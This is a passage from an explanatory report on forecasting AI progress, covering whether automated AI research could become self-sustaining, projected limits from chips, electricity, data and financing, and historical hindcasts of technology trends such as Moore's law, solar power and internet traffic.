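If the total return is above 1, growth speeds up even when the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. With the invented values a = 0.4, b = 0.7 and c = 0.5, the total is 0.75. When efficiency doubles, the yearly improvement is then multiplied by 2^0.75, or 1.68. Since that is less than double, the growth rate falls by 16%. If AI becomes much better at research, so that b = 1.7, the total is 1.25. A doubling of efficiency then multiplies the yearly improvement by 2.38, and the growth rate rises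 by 19%, so each further doubling arrives sooner than the last.

In this model, fully automated research can still slow down if ideas become harder to find faster than the machines improve. This conflicts with the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably bring about an "intelligence explosion".

In a calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, growth sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents appeared. If the index rises 14 points in a year, research productivity would have to increase about sevenfold to meet the threshold, but the 9% estimate implies a 3.3-fold increase.

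The 9% comes from engineers' reports of their own gains, a kind of evidence METR distrusts, so the true figure may be lower. Cunningham and colleagues see signs that it has been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest essay from September 2026, Naam estimates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply 1.7 times. These estimates are so far apart that it is largely unknown how close the loop is to sustaining itself.

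METR's 1.9× figure does not show whether the threshold has been reached, because Anthropic's budget and compute were growing throughout, and the threshold concerns what would happen if they stopped growing. The extra speed may also be confined to well-specified tasks. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a case in which AI rapidly gets better at optimising things that a computer can score, but improves far less at the broader work that most of the economy pays for.

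### How a need for compute could break the loop

Limited compute can weaken either of the loop's two steps. If new methods help mainly at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for past methods, c falls while training compute stays fixed. In the example above, lowering c from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the total return from 1.25 to 0.57, even though the AI researchers are as good as before.

Testing an idea for a better training method also takes chips, so a company with ten times as many ideas and the same number of chips may learn only slightly faster. This would lower b. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments each in August 2026 than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but the company notes that its compute had also grown a great deal. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model that month, other projects soon took up about 85% of the chips this freed, which suggests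 that compute was already scarce.

A shortage of people could slow AI research, just as a shortage of chips could. If agents handle the coding but humans still choose which ideas to pursue, human judgement limits the pace, and each extra agent adds less. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time.

METR saw no significant limit from compute, data or algorithms that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident in that conclusion because its view of the limits changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

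Companies can also get past a compute limit by buying more compute. This creates a slower loop through the economy, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8× in the first months of 2026. However, the money can help research only after the chips have been made and a data centre has been built to run them, which can take years.

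## Projections of the limits on chips, power, data and money

Training compute can't grow 5× a year indefinitely, because every run needs chips, electricity, training data and money, and the supply of each grows more slowly. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each supply would allow by the end of the decade.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP |
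|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across a network of US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays as signals pass between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, some 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power to run short first and chips second. The estimate assumed that runs would last two to nine months and that one company could obtain 10% to 40% of the supply. Epoch AI left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

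If training compute grew 5× a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, it would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in spring 2029. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a follow-up commissioned by Google DeepMind, concluded in 2025 that growth of 4× to 5× a year would probably continue until 2030, when the largest runs would use about 10^29 FLOP. Growth of 3.2× a year from Grok 4 would be enough to reach 10^29 by the beginning of 2030, so that figure could prove right even if growth slowed considerably.

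### How long a training run can usefully last

Longer runs account for about 1.4× of the yearly 5×, and this source of growth will probably run out first, because very long runs finish on outdated chips and methods. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants the best possible model on a given date. Starting T years beforehand buys T years of computing with the chips and methods of the starting date. The run's effective compute is then proportional to

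T × e^(−rT)

where r is the yearly growth, as a natural logarithm, in the effective compute that a dollar buys. The product is largest when T = 1/r. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.35×, r is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

Epoch AI also estimates that the limit on the length of a training run is 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend, frontier runs will reach this limit in May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. The calculation leaves out budget growth, which would favour shorter runs, because Epoch AI thinks developers can add newly bought chips during a run.

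The limit on the length of a training run depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. At Ho's guess of 10× a year, the best length falls to 4.6 months. It would be about 14 months if efficiency grew only 1.7× a year, roughly what Forethought's figures imply for constant compute.

Developers may not reason this way. The post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tested the model against real training runs. A defender of the model replied that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The defender still expected training runs to last no more than about a year.

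Once training runs stop getting longer, training compute would grow 3.6× a year instead of 5×, or 47-fold over three years instead of 125-fold. To keep up 5× growth, the number of chips in each run would have to grow about 3.5× a year instead of 2.5×.

### One company's share of the world's chips

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it was running. While runs are getting longer, that share rises 1.44× a year, because the capacity a run uses grows 3.6× a year and the chip supply grows 2.5×. If the total compute of a run keeps growing 5× a year once run length levels off, the share doubles every year.

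| Late in | Runs keep getting longer | Runs stop getting longer in late 2027 | Run length fixed from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2026 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 5% |
| 2027 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 2028 | 7% | 10% | 20% |
| 2029 | 11% | 21% | 40% |
| 2030 | 16% | 41% | 80% |

In practice, one training run can use far less than 100% of the world's AI capacity, because several companies compete for chips and each also needs them for experiments and for serving customers. Epoch AI guessed in a 2024 study that the best-supplied company might hold a third of AI capacity and devote 80% of it to one run, or about 26% of the total. Actual shares are smaller. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and 80% of that would be about 10% of the total.

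If runs stop getting longer in late 2027, a run growing 5× a year would pass the 10% ceiling in late 2028 and the 26% ceiling in early 2030. If runs had stopped getting longer in 2025, the dates would be late 2027 and early 2029. If runs keep getting longer, they would not pass the 26% ceiling until 2032, but by then they would last more than three years. So growth of 5× a year probably has to end by about 2030, unless chip output grows faster.

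The same argument applies to a company's total compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two leading companies start with a combined 20% share of the world's compute and grow theirs 4× a year while the world's total grows 3×. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. But world capacity has since been growing about 2.6× a year, and at that rate their share would reach 80% in just over three years, in early 2029.

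Companies can delay the effects of these limits by reallocating chips. Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), so a company can enlarge its final training run by running fewer experiments. It can also take over capacity from others. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent SpaceXAI's whole Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. Such deals don't add to the world's supply of chips, and they probably helped push up the hourly price of AI chips by about 30% that year.

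Chip production looks less restrictive, provided its growth continues. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 a single training run could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million in total by the end of 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, the total will be about 870 million by the end of 2029, more than eight times the 100 million estimated for a single run. Production has been limited less by the processors than by memory and advanced packaging, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies as the bottleneck in 2025.

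Using so many chips together is a separate problem. In Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph calculate that with present technology, a three-month training run above 2 × 10^28 FLOP would spend more time moving data than doing arithmetic. If training compute grows 5× a year from Grok 4, the largest runs would reach that size in late 2027. Longer runs and faster connections would raise the limit.

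In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gave a different reason to expect a slowdown. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a large data centre takes one to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. The essay estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and seeing its returns. It argues that growth will slow because investors will not fund the next increase until they have seen the returns on the last one. On this argument, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, rather than around 2030 as the trend implies.

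The slowdown had not appeared by 2026. The essay put growth in OpenAI's compute spending at 2.2× a year, but Epoch AI reports that the company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Most of the predicted delay comes later, when companies need new factories, so one year of faster spending doesn't refute the argument.

### Public text, synthetic data and practice environments

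*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much human-written text developers could train on. The revised version, which uses data up to 2024, puts the indexed web at about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. After duplicates are removed, 10% to 40% of this is good enough to use, but training on the same text several times can be as useful as having up to about five times as much text. Adjusting for both gives an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

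The largest training sets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4× a year. At that rate they would grow 40-fold, to 400 trillion, in 4.2 years. Villalobos and colleagues therefore give 2028 as the median date for using up the stock, with a range of 2026 to 2032. The date depends only weakly on the size of the stock. Twice as much text would postpone it by about nine and a half months, and ten times as much by 2.6 years.

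Data grows more slowly than compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, if training compute grows 5× a year, weights and text each grow 2.2× (the square root of 5), close to the observed 2.4×. When the text runs out, a developer can still enlarge the model, but with diminishing returns.

The 2025 update kept the main conclusion. Epoch AI found that training sets had been growing 2.7× a year, which brought the date forward to early 2028. It still judged that data in general would not run out by 2030. Images, audio and video might increase the stock tenfold or more. It is unclear how much models gain from such data, since they still performed worse on images than on text.

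Synthetic data has become more important. In reasoning training, a model attempts many problems in a practice environment, such as a software project with automatic tests, and learns from the attempts that succeed. DeepSeek used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and solutions to generate trillions of tokens of training data for R1, its 2025 reasoning model. A large company can generate enough text for this kind of training. In early 2024, OpenAI's models generated about 100 billion tokens a day for users, or 36 trillion a year, more than three times the size of the largest training sets of the time.

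Generated data may not be a full substitute, because a model's text reflects what it has already learned, and some important abilities may lie outside that. *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that reasoning training may mostly bring out abilities the model already gained in pre-training. The rapid gains on METR's tasks through 2026 are some evidence against a near-term limit of this kind, but those tasks have checkable answers, and practice environments work best for such tasks.

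Practice environments also use a lot of compute, because the model generates attempts and another program or model checks them. A shortage of text therefore increases the need for chips. Companies said in early 2025 that they could keep expanding compute for reasoning training at the same rate for only one or two more years before reaching the limits of their infrastructure.

### Electricity

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 how much power a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. That model was trained on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts at 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other equipment. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to halve the power needed, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by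 a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts (GW). The only existing US power plant that supplies more is the 6.8 GW Grand Coulee Dam.

This figure depends heavily on run length. The same calculation would give 17 GW if runs stayed at Llama's 72 days and 4.5 GW if they reached nine months.

Later projections are mostly higher. In April 2025, Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 GW by June 2030, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. *AI in 2030* projects about 10 GW for the largest training run. A white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, forecasts 4 to 16 GW, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

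Construction has been quick so far. In 2024, Epoch AI expected single sites to reach 1 to 5 GW by 2030. By 2026, the Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, already had about 1.1 GW, according to Epoch AI. The largest site is now SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

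Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best-supplied company could draw about 8 GW in 2030 from a network of sites across the United States, with a range of 2 to 45 GW. Going beyond the planned supply would mean building new gas or solar plants, which takes three to five years, so companies and utilities would have to decide by 2027 at the latest to have the power for a run in 2030. Cost is less of an obstacle, since power infrastructure would add only about 40% to the price of the chips.

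### Spending and cash flow

Capital expenditure by the largest cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) has kept to its trend. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, compared with the $155.1 billion projected in February. If the trend continues, the total will be about $770 billion for 2026 and more than $1 trillion for 2027.

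Financial analysts expect hyperscalers' capital spending to level off after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows it rising from $241 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. If spending kept growing at the recent rate of 70% a year, it would reach about $6.5 trillion in 2030. But analysts' recent forecasts have been too low. Their consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

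Epoch AI finds that operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment, has grown about 23% a year at the five companies, while capital expenditure has grown 70%. If those trends continue, the companies' total capital expenditure will exceed their total operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending already exceeded its cash flow by early 2026, and Amazon's was about to. On the same trends, Alphabet's would do so in early 2027, Meta's in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft's in 2028.

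That projection was too late for some companies. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash from operations left after capital expenditure, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026. The Next Web reported in October that data-centre construction had pushed Alphabet's and Meta's free cash flow below zero. All five companies were still profitable in mid-2026, because accounts spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life, but further growth in spending increasingly depends on savings, loans and new shares. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash flow alone*.

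Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion pays for Google's TPU chips, which a specially created company buys and leases to Anthropic, and $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites. If Anthropic stops paying for the chips, Broadcom, which helps to make them, covers the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders with this guarantee accept interest of 5.75% or less, while those without it get 8.5%. Google gives similar support for the data centres.

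Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. But the suppliers' guarantees link their finances to those of their customers. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom would have to pay at a time when demand for its chips was probably also falling.

In July 2026 the Bank of England listed a possible stock market bubble and AI companies' increasingly complex and opaque debt among the risks to financial stability, according to Taaffe-Maguire (2026), in *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence*. It also noted that the timing and size of the expected productivity gains were uncertain. In late November, Reuters reported that the Bank had warned more broadly that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were by then on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

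The Information says capital is becoming the main bottleneck and cites an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost at $38 billion. Epoch AI's April 2025 projection of $200 billion for a 9 GW supercomputer works out to only $22 billion per gigawatt. At $38 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, the same site would cost $340 billion to $450 billion.

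### What a slower input does to progress

Epoch AI expects the leading companies' compute growth to slow within a few years unless AI speeds up the whole economy, but it sees no reason to expect progress to stop. Even if spending on chips stopped growing, each dollar would buy about 1.49 times as much compute as the year before, and new chips would add to those already installed. If sales had been growing 2.5× a year until then, the world's stock of AI compute would still grow about fivefold in three years, ignoring chips that wear out.

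The next table applies each limit to a three-year period. The last column also assumes that algorithmic efficiency continues to grow 3× a year.

| What happens | Growth in training compute | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| The 5× trend continues | 125-fold | 3,400-fold |
| Runs stop getting longer | 47-fold | 1,260-fold |
| The largest run's share of chips also stops rising | 16-fold | 420-fold |
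| Spending on chips also stops growing | 5-fold | 140-fold |

If efficiency growth fell to 1.7× a year once spending levelled off, effective compute would rise about 26-fold instead of 140-fold.

Growth in compute could slow for a long time. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI is a transformative commercial success by then, and that the next increase in pre-training compute as large as this decade's would take until about 2050. That forecast depends on revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, and if growth like that continued for another year or two, companies could pay for much more compute than the forecast allows.

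## How past extrapolations of technology trends turned out

Limits on chips, power and money suggest that growth in training compute will slow, but estimates of when differ by years. Older technologies offer another kind of evidence, because their outcomes are known. Researchers can, for example, take the price of memory chips up to some past year, extend the trend and compare the forecast with actual prices, a method called hindcasting.

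### Hindcasts of cost trends

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They fitted six formulas to the data from before a given year and used them to forecast later costs.

Two simple formulas were among the best at forecasting technology costs. In the general form of Moore's law, the cost of a unit falls by a constant percentage each year. In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, the cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law was slightly more accurate, mainly at long horizons. A formula combining both laws fitted past data well but forecast badly.

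Moore's law and Wright's law forecast about equally well because production of almost every technology studied grew exponentially, which makes the two laws predict the same thing. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that their errors usually have the same direction and a similar size. Their predictions differ when production growth changes. If growth in chip production slowed, Wright's law predicts that chip prices would fall more slowly, while Moore's law predicts that they would keep falling at the same rate. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to test this difference.

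Forecasting errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting formulas. The square root of the error, measured in logarithms, also rose by about 0.025 for each year added to the forecasting horizon.

### The error formula

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large such errors should be. They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

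y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. In a random walk, a shock permanently changes the level from which later years start, whereas under an ordinary trend line, the technology returns to the line after a bad year.

The forecaster averages the last m yearly changes and extends that average τ years ahead from the latest value. The expected squared error is then

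K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the last bracket comes from future shocks, which add up however well the forecaster knows the drift. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift, which repeats in every forecast year and shrinks as the record gets longer. The middle factor accounts for estimating K from the same few years of data, and is infinite when there are only three yearly changes.

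Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies by making 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based only on the previous five yearly changes. Errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because a year of fast progress tends to be followed by another. A version of the formula that allows for this matched the data. Errors also shrank as the forecasts used more past data, from 4 to 16 yearly changes. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be somewhat slower than forecast.

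The record of training compute for frontier language models covers only about six yearly changes since 2020. Epoch AI's interval of 4× to 6× a year implies that K, the standard deviation of yearly changes in the logarithm of compute, is about 0.3, if the six changes were independent. The typical error of a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes, is K√(τ + τ²/m). For three years, this is 0.3 × √4.5 = 0.64, or a factor of 1.9. A 90% interval has to be about twice as wide on the logarithmic scale, which gives a factor of 3.6 in each direction. Growth of 5× a year would multiply compute by 125 in three years, with an interval of 35-fold to 450-fold. Cubing the ends of Epoch AI's interval gives only 64-fold to 216-fold, because this leaves out random variation in growth over those three years.

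The next table gives the same factor for other records and horizons, with K still at 0.3.

| Yearly changes in the record | 1 year ahead | 3 years ahead | 5 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 36 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

A value of 0.3 for K, the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, may be too low for training compute, because Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also have larger shocks. For transistors, K was about half the drift, which is the average yearly change on a log scale. If the same ratio held for training compute, K would be 0.77 and the three-year forecast interval would run from 5-fold to 3,400-fold growth.

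The formula may also suit training compute poorly, because training compute is a quantity and Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on costs. In exploratory work on production, they found that quantities seemed more likely than costs to depart from exponential growth.

### Failed trends drop out of the sample

These results probably make extrapolation look more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They chose which to drop using each technology's full record, including the years being forecast, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have seen. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

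Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken data, which excluded products that failed sooner. Farmer and Lafond got similar results after removing half of their technologies at random, but the remaining half had passed the same selection.

The number of modems in the United States grew about 60% a year from 1965 to 1970, to more than 150,000. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, calculate that the same rate would have produced 200 billion modems by 2000. Growth instead appears to have slowed to the 25% to 30% a year that forecasters projected around 1970.

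Problems with the data can make trend extrapolation look less accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond expect cleaner data to make forecasts more accurate, because the units in their data change over time. A television from 1980, for example, is a better product than one from 1950. Forecasts from cost trends were also more accurate than experts' forecasts for energy technologies in a 2021 comparison by Meng and co-authors, cited in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*.

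### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later the head of Intel, had only a few years of data showing that the number of components on the cheapest integrated circuits had doubled every year. He predicted that the number would reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he cut the predicted pace to a doubling every two years.

That slower forecast held for decades. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Doubling every two years from there would give 2.4 billion by 2011, and one of Intel's largest processors that year had 2.6 billion. The cost of a transistor fell just as steadily, by about 39% a year over the 38 years in Farmer and Lafond's data.

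Moore's law lasted partly because the industry planned its investment around it. From the 1990s, chipmakers published shared roadmaps that set out what each new generation of chips would require and when. Suppliers of lenses, chemicals and machines could invest years ahead, knowing their customers would be ready. Companies expected to lose sales to competitors if they fell behind the schedule.

Even so, growth in transistor counts slowed. Intel said in 2015 that the doubling time had lengthened from two years to about two and a half, which reduces growth over a decade from 32-fold to 16-fold. The last of the international roadmaps appeared in 2016. Processors' clock speeds, which had risen along with transistor counts, had already levelled off in the mid-2000s. In 2000, extrapolating transistor counts would have worked well for another decade, while extrapolating clock speeds would have failed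 within about five years.

### Solar power

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy policy, repeatedly underestimated solar power by assuming that annual installations would stop growing. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook* describes how the main scenario in the agency's yearly report kept annual installations at about their current level. When installations rose, the next report started from the higher figure and again kept them flat.

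Reports by the International Energy Agency (IEA) from 2002 to 2010 projected that the world would add 1 to 5 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2015, but it added 50, according to Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), published by the campaign group Greenpeace. The baseline scenario in the IEA's 2018 report still had annual additions declining until 2035, as pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) noted.

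The IEA's scenarios describe what would follow from certain policies and are not meant as forecasts. But a review of every report from 1993 to 2022 found that even the most ambitious scenarios vastly underestimated solar growth, according to pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025). The reports' projections of total energy demand, which grows slowly, were largely accurate. The IEA's short-term forecasts of renewable growth were also too low. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021) reports that the agency raised its forecast of wind and solar growth for 2021 by nearly 40% within a year, after overestimating the effect of the pandemic.

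Extending the exponential trend in solar production also gave a poor forecast. Farmer and Lafond noted that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if its growth continued. In the IEA's high-renewables scenario, solar panels would supply 16% of electricity by 2050. Solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is about a fifth of final energy use. The extrapolation will therefore be several times too high, but the IEA's 2050 figure is probably too low.

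Financial analysts' forecasts of a plateau in AI spending after 2027 resemble the IEA's solar forecasts, and the analysts have also had to raise their near-term figures sharply. The analysts could still be right this time. Solar panels became about 10% cheaper every year, which kept attracting new buyers, while AI spending already exceeds some companies' cash flow.

### Internet traffic

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies overestimated how fast internet traffic was growing. Dreazen's Wall Street Journal article *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* traces the claim that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5× a year, to UUNet, a subsidiary of the telecoms company WorldCom. The claim appeared in a 1997 white paper, and the US Commerce Department repeated it in 1998. In September 2000, a UUNet executive was still saying that usage had doubled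 every three months for five years, which would be 16× a year.

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T Labs, found that internet traffic had grown as fast as claimed only briefly. Traffic on the main US networks rose from 16 terabytes a month in December 1994 to about 1,500 two years later, almost tenfold a year, as web browsers brought in the general public. It then went back to doubling each year, as it had in the early 1990s, and reached 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month by the end of 2000. *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) had already reported the annual doubling.

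Simple arithmetic would have shown that internet traffic could not have kept growing 16-fold a year. Odlyzko calculates in *Internet growth* that this rate, sustained from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, would have multiplied traffic 17 million times. Each of 500 million users would have had to average about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock, when most had modems that could send at most 28,000.

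People familiar with UUNet told Dreazen that the company routinely counted its network's capacity as traffic. WorldCom said the figure had referred to capacity and that it had not meant to mislead anyone. Capacity was growing quickly because UUNet was rushing to fill orders from internet providers.

Network builders also applied the internet's growth rate to all communications, although the internet was a small part of the total. *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (Odlyzko, 2002) gives the shares and growth rates at the end of 1997. The last column extends each rate for four years.

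| Use of US long-distance networks | Share of bandwidth, 1997 | Growth per year | Growth by end of 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 16-fold |
| Private business lines | 45% | 40% | 3.8-fold |
| Voice calls | 45% | 10% | 1.5-fold |

Odlyzko estimated that demand grew about 4-fold over four years. Over the same period, fibre capacity grew about 500-fold, because companies laid five times as many miles of fibre and new equipment sent 100 times as much data through each strand.

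Companies had spent $50 billion or more on the new fiber networks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Telecom's Fiber Pipe Dream* (2002). The price of a connection from New York to London fell from $14 million in 1997 to $350,000 five years later. Global Crossing, which had built one of the Atlantic cables, went bankrupt, as did many of its competitors.

The fall in prices is better evidence of a fibre glut than the most quoted figure, an estimate cited by Dreazen that only 2.7% of installed US fibre was in use. That figure exaggerates the overbuilding, because companies had deliberately laid spare strands to avoid digging up streets again. Some analysts quoted by the Berkeley Daily Planet (2002) thought that the fibre already in operation could not meet demand.

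Even the true growth rate was too fast for the industry's usual planning. Companies sold capacity on undersea cables in 25-year contracts, but Odlyzko pointed out that a customer whose traffic doubled every year would need almost ten times as much capacity within three years, so the contract would be useful for only about that long.

### How AI's trends compare

Extrapolation worked best for technologies with a long record, a directly measurable quantity and continued investment. Among AI's trends, chip performance per dollar comes closest to meeting these conditions. It has improved at about the same rate over nine years as over the last three, and it measures cost, as the quantities in the hindcasts do. The cost of a given amount of computation falls about 33% a year, compared with 36% for memory chips and 39% for transistors in Farmer and Lafond's data.

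AI's other records are shorter, and some of the fastest growth rates come from the shortest periods. METR's 89-day doubling time for task length uses only models released since 2024. The internet's tenfold growth also lasted about two years, and sales of AI chips had a shorter burst in 2023. With so little data, the choice of forecasting model can determine the forecast. *The structure of technological learning* reports that equally defensible models gave very different cost projections for equipment that makes hydrogen from water. The dispute over fitting logistic curves to METR's data is similar.

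Measurement is also weaker for AI, because outsiders have to estimate training compute and algorithmic efficiency from incomplete data. Like the claim about internet traffic, many of the figures come from one or two organisations, mainly Epoch AI and METR. Unlike the source of that claim, both publish their methods, and other researchers have re-analysed METR's results. METR's assessment of Anthropic is an exception, because outsiders can't see most of the evidence behind it.

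Investment in AI has continued so far, but it increasingly depends on borrowing, as investment in fibre networks did. Unlike bandwidth prices, which fell 65% in each of the two years before mid-2002, the hourly price of AI chips rose about 30% in 2026, which suggests that AI computing power is scarce. But scarcity was also reassuring in the 1990s, when Global Crossing quickly found buyers for the capacity on its first Atlantic cable, and this eased doubts about whether the world needed more.

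If investment fell, several AI trends could slow together. Companies would buy fewer chips, so training compute would grow more slowly. Chips would also improve more slowly under Wright's law, and so would algorithmic efficiency if it depends on scale. The hindcasts are a poor guide to how large forecast errors would be in that case, because production grew roughly exponentially for almost all the technologies in the data.

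## Experiments and scored forecasts on how people judge compounding growth

The International Energy Agency's solar scenarios kept yearly installations flat while actual installations multiplied. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied a similar error in individuals called exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how large a compounding quantity will become. If officials and voters share the bias, they may respond to AI too late even when they have good data on its growth. It is much less clear whether the bias also explains why so many forecasts of AI progress were too low.

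### Extending a series of numbers

In the best-known experiment, published in 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index for five years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked them to estimate intuitively its value in the tenth year. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so continued growth gives roughly 22,000. Ninety percent of the participants gave an estimate less than half that size.

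The answers fitted a simple model, which Wagenaar and Timmers restated in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978). People continue the series by multiplying, but by too small a factor. If the true factor is e^b, they behave as if it were

α × e^(βb)

where α is 1 or a little more and β is typically below 0.2. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, a person treats growth of 2.7× a year as 1.2× and expects the pollution index to reach about 400. The same person would treat growth of 5× a year as 1.4×, and would expect training compute to grow 2.6-fold in three years instead of 125-fold.

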